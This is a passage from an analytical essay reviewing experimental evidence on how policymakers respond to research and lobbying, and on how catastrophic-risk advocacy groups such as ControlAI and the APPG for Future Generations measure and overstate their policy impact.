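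In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) looked for errors in how people adjust their estimates to new evidence. They recruited 400 people, mostly at the workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Each participant estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment and how likely each possible effect was. They then saw invented results from two studies and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant had expected.

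Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Participants as a whole gave more weight to good news than to bad. The difference was 0.17 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the new results and 1 means adopting them completely. When Vivalt and Coville left out people whose answers lay outside that scale, the difference fell to 0.08 and could have been due to chance. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise the results were, but the evidence for this was weaker. In a simulation, someone reading six studies expected a gain of 4.5 percentage points with both errors and 4.1 without them.

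Vivalt and Coville's result suggests that an official who believes the existing pandemic plan is sound would give too little weight to a brief about its gaps. But Hjort and colleagues found no such bias against bad news among the Brazilian officials. Briscese and List, in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments in Policymaking*, also found that over-optimistic policymakers adjusted their views after a large trial showed a widely used programme did not work. Policymakers can evidently accept bad news when it comes from a direct test of something they already do. Nobody can test a plan for an engineered pandemic that way, although an emergency exercise can reveal some of the plan's faults.

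Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 participants to divide real money between cash payments to poor families, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one participant's choice, drawn at random. Participants who saw less precise results for the cash payments gave them 8.4 percentage points less of the money and gave research 5.7 points more. A government that is told frankly about uncertainty may therefore commission a study instead of adopting a policy. When Ord and colleagues asked for action on AI, the government similarly promised in its National AI Strategy to assess and evaluate. Vivalt and Coville also found that people took more notice of precision when they saw the number of participants in a study than when they saw a statistical range, and that number is easy to include in a brief.

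#### Very large numbers

Much of the argument for work on catastrophic risk depends on scale, since a disaster that kills a billion people is a thousand times worse than one that kills a million. Toma and Bell (2022) tested how much officials respond to differences in scale in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*. In 2021, 192 federal employees from 22 American agencies answered a survey about how much various programmes were worth, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

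The participants valued programmes with more impact more highly, but by much less than the difference in impact. Toma and Bell put the elasticity at 0.33, at which doubling a programme's impact would make officials value it about 26 per cent more. If this held for much larger differences, a programme that saved a thousand times as many lives would seem only about ten times as valuable. Toma and Bell did not test differences that large, and real officials might do better or worse.

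The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* also tested two aids, one that showed programmes side by side and another that combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. The aids raised the elasticity by 0.20, so that doubling a programme's impact increased the value participants placed on it by about 44 per cent. Participants were also much more likely to say they felt more certain after using the aids. A group that wants officials to compare a pandemic measure with a flood measure could therefore put the two side by side in its brief.

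In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed policymakers descriptions of evidence, randomly varying the cost, effect, political context and research method. Participants based their recommendations mainly on the size of the effect and on whether the policy was feasible and suited their circumstances. The research's method, sample size and statistical significance hardly mattered to them. The Brazilian officials did pay more for large studies, but sample size and location were the only features they saw before deciding.

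Catastrophic-risk groups can seldom say how many deaths a proposal would prevent, so they can't offer the figure that appears to sway policymakers most. They can do more to show that a proposal is feasible, by giving its cost, the team responsible and the next suitable date.

### When officials have the evidence and still don't act

Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of "nudges" (*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, 2024). These nudges were small changes to letters and other messages, meant to get more people to pay a bill or apply for a job, for example. The cities had results from their own residents, so they did not need an outside group to tell them what worked, but they adopted the new message in only 27 per cent of cases.

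Cities were much more likely to keep a message if the trial had altered one they were already sending. They adopted about two-thirds of those changes, but only about one in eight of the new messages. The strength of the results did little to predict which messages they kept. When a city already sends a letter every year, someone has the job of sending it and can leave the better wording in the template, whereas a new letter needs someone to take it on. The researchers did not assign cities to old or new messages at random, so cities may also have cared more about the services that already had a letter.

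Spending on larger programmes does not appear to follow the evidence more closely. *Program Evaluations and Policy Spending* (Rao 2024) compared the results of 128 evaluations of cash payments to poor families in Latin America and the Caribbean with later spending on the same programmes. It found no relationship, and the data were good enough to rule out a large one. This was not a randomised trial either, but it covers expensive, politically visible policies that experimenters can't easily assign by lottery.

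After the House of Lords committee on risk planning reported, the British government changed an existing assessment but did not create a new office, which fits the pattern in the American cities. A group that can achieve part of its aim by changing an existing form, exercise or yearly review has good reason to ask for that first.

### Experiments on legislators

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Max Crowley and colleagues tested a way of connecting researchers with the US Congress. The trial covered 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers who worked on children and families. Project staff asked randomly chosen offices what the member was working on, then arranged meetings with researchers who knew the subject. Those offices later said they valued research for understanding issues more than the other offices did, and the bills they introduced drew on research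 more often. The project did not ask members to support a particular bill, and the trial did not show that the bills were better or more likely to pass.

Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) tested something closer to lobbying. Legislative staff in one American state briefed randomly chosen legislators about particular bills, and the briefed legislators were more likely to cosponsor them. A cosponsor publicly supports a bill but does not have to do anything else for it, so cosponsoring one is similar to signing ControlAI's statement.

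But lobbying sometimes has no detectable effect. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Zelizer, Michael Joel Camp and Mike Schwam-Baird, reports four more experiments, in which advocates in two state legislatures lobbied randomly chosen legislators. The researchers found no evidence that the lobbying changed the positions these legislators took. The advocates were arguing for a side on real bills, as campaign groups routinely do.

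Even getting a meeting depends on who asks. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members (*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, 2016). All the members had donated to political campaigns, but the organisation randomly chose which offices to tell. Senior people, such as the member of Congress or the chief of staff, made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew it would be meeting donors.

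Kalla and Broockman did not test whether the donors then changed anyone's mind. Their result suggests one reason why Akash Wasil, who relied only on email to get meetings in Washington, mostly met junior staff. Donations matter less in British politics, where parties spend far less on elections, so the result is a poor guide to how peers or MPs choose whom to meet.

### How an effect and a null result can both be right

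Participants had to do different things in each trial. Those in the Beynon study had to form an opinion, Zelizer's legislators had to add their name to a bill, and the Brazilian mayors had to get an office to send letters. The same 45 minutes of information is unlikely to have the same effect on all three. The mayors also had unusual freedom to act, because a Brazilian mayor can decide alone whether to send tax reminders, while a legislator who becomes convinced of something still needs a majority.

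Information can change people's views most when they have not yet thought about a subject, as with the readers who knew nothing about bio-fortification. Legislators have often settled their position on a bill that parties and interest groups are already fighting over. A lobbyist's visit then adds little to what they know, and changing sides would annoy a party or interest group. The Brazilian mayors did not face this problem with reminder letters, because nobody was campaigning against the letters.

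Small trials can also miss an effect that exists. If 30 per cent of legislators would cosponsor a bill without a briefing and 40 per cent would with one, a trial with 50 briefed and 50 unbriefed legislators would detect the difference only about one time in five. To detect it four times out of five, researchers would need about 350 legislators in each group. That total of about 700 is more than the House of Commons has, and most American state legislatures are far smaller. Four null results in a row are harder to attribute to chance than one, but they still fit a small effect better than no effect.

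Positive results from small trials are likely to be exaggerated, because a trial too small to detect the true effect reliably will mostly reach statistical significance when chance has inflated its estimate. Journals have also tended to prefer positive findings, so the published trials probably make briefings look more effective than they are.

Trial results are also harder to interpret because legislators talk to each other. If a briefed member persuades an unbriefed colleague, the difference between the two groups shrinks. García Martínez saw ControlAI's supporters bring in their colleagues. A trial in Westminster might therefore underestimate the effect of briefings when they work best.

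### One hundred briefed offices

In Brazil, about 42 in 100 municipalities whose mayors attended the session used reminders afterward. If those mayors were otherwise like the ones in the comparison group, about 32 in 100 would have used reminders without it. On that basis, a group might expect 100 meetings to produce about 10 extra adoptions.

The estimate of 10.3 has a standard error of 5.3, a measure of how much the estimate would vary if the trial were repeated. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It runs from just below 0 to almost 21, so the session may have had no effect, or an effect twice as large as estimated.

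The effect per invitation was smaller than the effect per attendee, because only 37.9 per cent of invited mayors attended. For every 100 invitations, there were about 4 extra adoptions, with a range from 0 to 8.

The figure shrinks much more if hardly anyone would adopt the policy without help. The session raised the use of reminders by 10 percentage points, an increase of about a third. If a briefing on an unfamiliar policy had the same proportional effect, and 2 in 100 offices would have adopted that policy anyway, 100 briefings would produce less than one extra adoption.

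| | Extra adoptions | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mayors attend the session | 10 | 0 to 21 |
| 100 mayors receive an invitation | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| 100 officials attend, but only 2 would have adopted the policy anyway | 0.7 | 0 to 1.3 |

Nobody knows whether a briefing's effect is closer to a fixed number of points or a fixed proportion. For a new policy, the two assumptions give estimates that differ by a factor of about 15, so the choice between them matters more than the statistical uncertainty.

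The example also shows how a group's own count can overstate its effect. An organisation that briefed these 100 mayors and then counted the municipalities that used reminders would report 42 successes, about four times as many as it had caused. It could exclude municipalities that were already sending reminders before the session, as ControlAI excludes existing supporters, but it would still take credit for those that would have started anyway.

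### From tax letters to catastrophic risk

Tax reminder letters were close to an ideal subject for outreach, which is partly why Hjort and colleagues chose them. They are cheap, easy to introduce and not politically sensitive. Almost a third of comparable municipalities already used them, and six studies had measured their effect. A mayor could see within a year or so whether more people were paying, and could stop sending the letters if the results were disappointing.

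A law that lets ministers shut down dangerous AI systems has none of these advantages. No country can show how many disasters such a law has prevented, companies and experts dispute whether it is necessary, and a government that passes it may never find out if it was right. Most protection against catastrophe also costs money every year, whereas reminder letters raise revenue. As a forecast for binding rules on AI, the 10-point effect is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

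The experimental evidence may be a better guide to research groups' more modest requests, such as adding coronaviruses to a risk assessment, running an emergency exercise or publishing guidance on DNA screening. These measures cost little and fit work that officials already do, like the altered letters that American cities usually kept. But officials cannot check the results as easily as a mayor can check tax receipts, and most of these measures would need more than one person's agreement.

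The messenger also differs. The mayors heard about reminders at their own association's convention, in a session that carried the names of Columbia and Harvard. Hjort and colleagues warn that the mayors might have responded differently to a think tank or a journalist. A campaign group that writes to legislators uninvited starts with less trust, though a joint event with a body that officials already know would come closer to the conditions in Brazil.

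The finding about prior opinions is more encouraging for these groups, at least on new subjects. Most of the parliamentarians García Martínez briefed knew little about AI. They resembled the readers who had no opinion on bio-fortification, so a clear explanation could strongly influence their views. This opportunity will not last if legislators adopt party positions on AI, and it hardly exists for nuclear weapons, because most politicians formed their opinions on them long ago. An opinion formed in one meeting may also be easy to change in a later meeting with a technology company.

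Schiff and Schiff's experiment on American state legislators did concern AI, but it measured whether offices engaged with an email, which is several steps short of adopting a policy. ControlAI could run a more useful trial. It could randomly select 50 of the next 100 legislators who agree to a briefing, brief them immediately, and brief the other 50 three months later. Everyone would get a meeting, and both groups would consist of legislators interested enough to accept one. Just before the later briefings began, ControlAI would count the signatures in each group.

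If about half of the early group signed, which is the usual rate, and only a tenth of the waiting group did, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, even with so few people. If a third of the waiting group signed instead, much of the conversion rate would reflect existing interest or pressure from elsewhere. To see whether the briefings led to anything more demanding than a signature, ControlAI could also track both groups' speeches and parliamentary questions over the same three months.

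Such a trial need not cost much. Beynon and colleagues had a grant of £28,500 for theirs, not counting the time some of the authors gave, and ControlAI would be holding the meetings anyway. The main drawback is that half of the legislators would be briefed later, which a campaign might not accept in a month when Parliament was about to vote on AI. The trial also could not show whether the briefings changed the law, because there would be no unbriefed Parliament for comparison.

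## How groups judge whether they changed policy

Donors have to choose which groups to support, often for only a year or two at a time. Few groups run randomised trials, so donors rely heavily on what the groups report about themselves.

These reports mix four kinds of result. An activity is something the group's own staff do, such as holding a meeting. An intermediate result is something other people do that does not change policy, such as signing a statement or holding a debate. A commitment is a promise from someone with the power to change the policy. An implemented change is a difference in what the government does.

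| | APPG for Future Generations on risk assessment | APPG for Future Generations in Scotland | ControlAI in Britain, to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | A paper and a launch event | Help with drafting a party resolution | More than 160 meetings |
| Intermediate result | A Lords committee on risk planning | The party conference passes the resolution | 125 signatures and two Lords debates |
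| Commitment | A review of the government's method | A new law and a commissioner | None |
| Implemented change | A longer time horizon for some risks | None by December 2025 | None |

### Why reports stop at meetings and signatures

Sam Hilton, who ran the APPG's secretariat, thinks groups mostly report on their policy work very badly. Writing as weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, he says they present meetings and newspaper mentions as impact, or make claims too vague to check. He wants funders to demand better reporting.

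A group can count its meetings when it writes its report, but a change in policy may take five years, and by then the grant has ended and the people who did the work have often left. The change may also be in a classified document that the group will never see.

A policy success can come too late to be counted in a group's report. Hilton was finishing the first report of the APPG for Future Generations when the House of Lords agreed to set up the committee on risk planning. He remarked that the group had just gone from "having almost no impact" to "having some impact". If the report had come out a few weeks earlier, the same year's work would have looked much worse to a donor.

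Groups can also report very large figures for intermediate results, which look good in a grant application. In their 2021 report, Brian and Hilton counted 266 media items about a publication on future generations, with a "global reach" of 92 million people, but the bill that the publication promoted has not become law. They also reported that everyone who answered a feedback survey said the group had helped their work. They do not give the number of respondents, but all the percentages are consistent with 11, and the group had approached people in its own network.

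Brian and Hilton tried to separate results they had worked for, such as an endorsement they had requested, from signs that their ideas were spreading without them. They were cautious about claiming credit for the second kind, and called their role in the United Nations' 2021 proposals on future generations "negligible", although they had spoken to UN staff that June.

Funders do not always ask for evidence that a policy was implemented. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, lists six items as the group's successes. Two end in a government commitment, and the other four are memberships, events, support for a bill and the creation of the Lords committee. None is an implemented change. The recommendation also repeats the group's overcount of parliamentarians at the launch of the risk paper.

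### Size, attribution and counterfactual contribution

Hilton scores each policy change in three ways. The first is the size of the impact, which he rates low, medium or high by how far the change advances the organisation's long-term goals. He does not judge whether those goals are good, so a group that campaigned for a harmful law could score "high".

The second score is attribution, the organisation's share of all the outside work behind the change. The third is counterfactual contribution, the probability that the change would not have happened without the organisation. These two percentages can differ greatly, though people easily confuse them.

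Suppose ten groups work for a law on DNA screening. One does the research, another drafts the bill, a third finds a sponsor, and so on. Each does a tenth of the work, and the law fails if any of them drops out. A group's attribution is its share of the work, so each has 10 per cent and the ten shares add up to 100 per cent. A group's counterfactual contribution is how much less likely the law would be without it. The law would certainly fail without any given group, so each contribution is 100 per cent and the ten add up to 1,000 per cent.

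Counterfactual contributions can also add up to less than 100 per cent. If two groups run equal campaigns and either alone would have changed the policy, each has an attribution of 50 per cent but a counterfactual contribution of zero, because the policy would have changed without it.

A donor deciding whether to keep one group open needs the counterfactual figure, which estimates how policy would have differed without that group. But if ten donors each use this figure to credit the group they funded with the whole of the same law, they count that law ten times. Attribution prevents this by dividing the credit among the groups, but it undervalues a group that does a small, necessary job nobody else would do.

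Attribution also leaves out everyone inside government. A group credited with half the outside work on a reform may have contributed far less than the official who spent two years getting departments to agree to it.

### Hilton's revised scores

Brian and Hilton first published scores of this kind in 2021. In December 2025, as he was leaving the project, Hilton looked at what had happened since and scored the work again.

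| | 2021 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **British risk assessment** | | |
| Impact | High | Medium |
| Attribution | 85% | 50% |
| Counterfactual contribution | 67% | 67% |
| **Scotland's planned commissioner** | | |
| Impact | Medium | Low |
| Attribution | 95% | 45% |
| Counterfactual contribution | 95% | 95% |

The 2021 scores for risk assessment cover only the government's promise to review its method. The 2025 scores also cover the Lords committee, so the attribution scores of 85 per cent in 2021 and 50 per cent in 2025 are not exactly comparable.

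Hilton lowered his assessment of the impact on risk because the improvements were real but smaller than he had hoped, and he put a question mark after "medium" because much of the work is secret. He set attribution at 50 per cent because others, including CLTR, had also worked to get the recommendations adopted. He gave similar reasons for both cuts to the Scottish scores.

The 67 per cent is the most carefully explained of the figures. Before writing their paper on risk management, Hilton and his colleagues would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at below 10 per cent. Officials agreed so easily that Brian and Hilton raised that chance to about a third, a sensible revision that few groups would report to donors.

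The 95 per cent figure for Scotland is harder to accept. Charities there were already campaigning on sustainable development, and Brian and Hilton thought they had led the Scottish National Party to change the title of the promised bill. These charities might well have won a similar promise by themselves. Hilton cut the group's attribution by more than half because of what others had done, but did not reconsider whether those others could have won the promise without the group.

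In both years Hilton scored his own work, and nobody outside the group checked the percentages. He had less reason to exaggerate in 2025 than in 2021 because he was no longer raising money for the group, and he lowered four of his six scores. But an official who had worked on the review might have given 20 per cent where he gave 67, and nothing he published would show which figure was right.

The new scores also raise the estimated cost of each policy change. In 2021 Brian and Hilton estimated one major policy success for every £35,000 spent, counting three successes (the committee, the review and the Scottish plan) against about £101,500 over 28 months. Hilton now treats the committee and the review as one. If each of the two remaining changes is weighted by its counterfactual score, the group caused about 1.6 changes, at about £63,000 each. This is still very little money for even a modest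 improvement in how a country assesses its risks, although it leaves out the higher salaries the staff could have earned elsewhere.

Hilton scored only the successes, leaving out the campaign for Lord Bird's future generations bill, on which the group spent about £25,000 over the two reporting periods without getting a law passed. Brian and Hilton had warned in 2021 that their success might not last, because an exceptionally successful year is usually partly luck.

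### ControlAI against eight other campaigns

Another way to judge a group is to compare it with similar groups. In 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's British campaign with eight others and concluded that it was at or near the top in recruiting parliamentarians. They counted 125 signatories in a reported 16 months, with about three staff working on Parliament. They considered the closest match to be Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and won 246 supporters in about five and a half years.

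The 16-month count starts in December 2024. But García Martínez says ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking them to support the statement in September, and did so systematically from November. Counting from September gives 20 months.

The totals also cover different legislatures. ControlAI's 125 supporters include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, while all of Zero Hour's supporters are MPs or peers.

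| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Supporters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, as stated | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, from September 2024 | 125 | 20 months | 75 |
| ControlAI, from September 2024, MPs and peers only | 93 | 20 months | 56 |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |

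With both corrections, ControlAI's figure is about a quarter higher than Zero Hour's, instead of more than double. Using the earlier start date alone puts ControlAI behind the People's Pledge. Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament, so it won 22 to 45 supporters there per person each year, compared with ControlAI's 19 at Westminster. But Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs, and ControlAI started without a comparable base.

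Zero Hour's average over five and a half years may also be misleading. Campaigns usually sign up the most sympathetic politicians first, so their yearly rate tends to fall over time. The fairest comparison would use Zero Hour's first 20 months.

The campaigns asked for different things too. lgonza and the co-author rate the requests by ControlAI and Zero Hour as equally demanding, but Zero Hour wants politicians to back a particular bill, while ControlAI's statement asks the government to keep a promise it has already made. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which the House of Commons almost never debates. Some of the other comparisons are too loose to be useful, since Greenpeace was collecting pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign from local councillors.

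In ControlAI's favour, its subject was much newer. Zero Hour started after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency, whereas hardly any legislator had taken a position on extinction from AI. This made ControlAI's first signatures harder to get, but it may have made later ones easier, because the parties had no settled policy for their MPs to contradict.

lgonza and the co-author have declared their ties to ControlAI, which also supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. They published their figures openly, which is why anyone can recalculate them. Their ties matter more for the choices they made, such as which campaigns to include, when to start the clock and what counts as a demanding request. Several of those choices favoured ControlAI.

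They also conclude that further funding for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The rate of signatures is not enough to show this. The Big Ask is famous because the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI had also been running for 18 months when its supporters proposed their unsuccessful amendment on emergency shutdowns. The Big Ask had perhaps five times as many people working on Parliament and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, so ControlAI did well to get that far.

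*The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* includes some evidence of what the signatures meant. In it, a sceptic describes searching for what five randomly chosen ControlAI signatories in the House of Commons had said about AI. Only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence, and he was later chosen to lead the Commons debate on advanced AI. The sceptic doubted that superintelligence was a priority even for Lake. Five MPs are too few to estimate a rate, but anyone could repeat the search for all of ControlAI's signatories in a few days.

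### Whether to pay for research or advocacy

Donors find it hard to divide money between people who study AI policy and people who promote it, because the evidence of impact is weak. In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe argued that donors had the balance wrong. He ran the Center for AI Policy, an American group that lobbied Congress for safety laws. His series of essays opened with an appeal for money, warning that the group would have to close if none came within 30 days. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* reports that the group did close.

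Green-Lowe's main claim in *An Activist View of AI Governance* is that the United States had about three AI governance researchers for every advocate, when advocates should have outnumbered researchers. He counted roughly 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates from organisations' websites and staff profiles. He left out his own ten employees and did not publish the list, so others cannot easily check how he classified people who do both jobs.

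He compares research to surveying on a building site, where one surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders but five can do little for a single builder. Research changes a law only if somebody takes it to a legislator, he argues, so extra papers add little when few people can do that. He estimates that a typical congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, which leaves no time to look for papers.

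The comparison with surveyors is weak because a surveyor can work on only one site at a time, while a good paper can serve advocates in Washington, London and Ottawa at once, and for years afterwards. The right proportion of researchers could therefore be higher than that of surveyors on a building site, so a ratio of three to one does not prove that there are too many researchers.

The argument for doing research first is that advocates need to know what to ask for. *Components of Strategic Clarity* describes the long-term study of AI governance as a young field with few active researchers, many undeveloped lines of work and little agreement about which near-term goals would help. An advocate might therefore win a law that makes things worse, for example by pushing AI development into a country with weaker rules. Legislators seldom return to a subject soon after passing a law on it, so a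 mistake could last for years.

Green-Lowe replied that some measures were clearly better than nothing, such as requiring a company to get an outside opinion before it released a very expensive model. He also thought that waiting would not make the subject easier, because AI was changing faster each year. His argument is convincing for simple requirements like audits, but less so for a ban on superintelligence, because officials will immediately ask how to define superintelligence and detect violations.

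García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money but puts less weight on the ratio. She calls research a necessary first step, and says parliamentarians' objections have raised policy questions for ControlAI that took months to think through. Advocates who bring such questions back to researchers make the research more useful. Green-Lowe, who describes research and advocacy as separate jobs, leaves this out.

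Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in his conclusion, as do researchers who reply that the field needs more research. He also complained that funders seemed to have no formal criteria for judging advocacy groups and went by impressions, a complaint that applies to both sides. If he was right, funders could not have known whether his group deserved to close.

The balance may also have changed since Green-Lowe wrote. In early 2025 a visit from almost any informed person would have helped many congressional offices. By the end of 2026 legislators were considering detailed bills and needed people who could tell them whether a particular threshold or inspection power would work. Answering those questions takes research, but of a more practical kind than most of what he criticised.

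### Better evidence

A group could write down its predictions before a campaign starts. The APPG came close to this in its 2020 strategy, which included two policy targets: at least one policy change directly attributable to the group, and government adoption of at least one policy the group had raised. The group counted both as met, but many different events would have met such broad targets.

A better prediction includes the policy change, the date, and the probability of the change with and without the group's campaign. Before publishing its risk paper, the APPG could have estimated the chance that the next public risk register would assess some risks over five years, for example 10 per cent if the group did nothing and 30 per cent if it campaigned. An outside forecaster who knew the civil service could have independently estimated the chance without a campaign. One such prediction proves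 little, because the change might have happened for other reasons. After 20 or 30 predictions, donors could see whether the changes happened about as often as the group had expected, and whether they happened more often than outsiders had expected without the campaigns.

Interviews with officials would help show why a policy changed. The interviewer should not work for the group, and should first ask officials what influenced the policy without mentioning any organisation. If several officials name the same paper unprompted, that is much stronger evidence than a thank-you letter, which a senior official may send to be polite. The interviewer should also talk to officials who rejected the group's ideas. Officials change posts often, so interviews need to happen within months, while people still remember who said what.

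Hilton recommends that groups review their results after five years and again after ten. His own review shows why, since both changes he had scored in 2021 looked smaller by 2025. A small group can't do these reviews if it has closed, and Hilton could do his only because he was still in touch with the project and willing to do the work.

Funders are better placed than the groups themselves to organise an evaluation, because they outlast most of the groups they support and often fund several that worked on the same policy. One evaluator could score the APPG, CLTR and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk together for the changes to British risk assessment. The evaluator would have to divide the credit so that the shares add up to 100 per cent, which no group has to do when it scores itself. The review could also cover failed campaigns, so that donors see what they spent on those.
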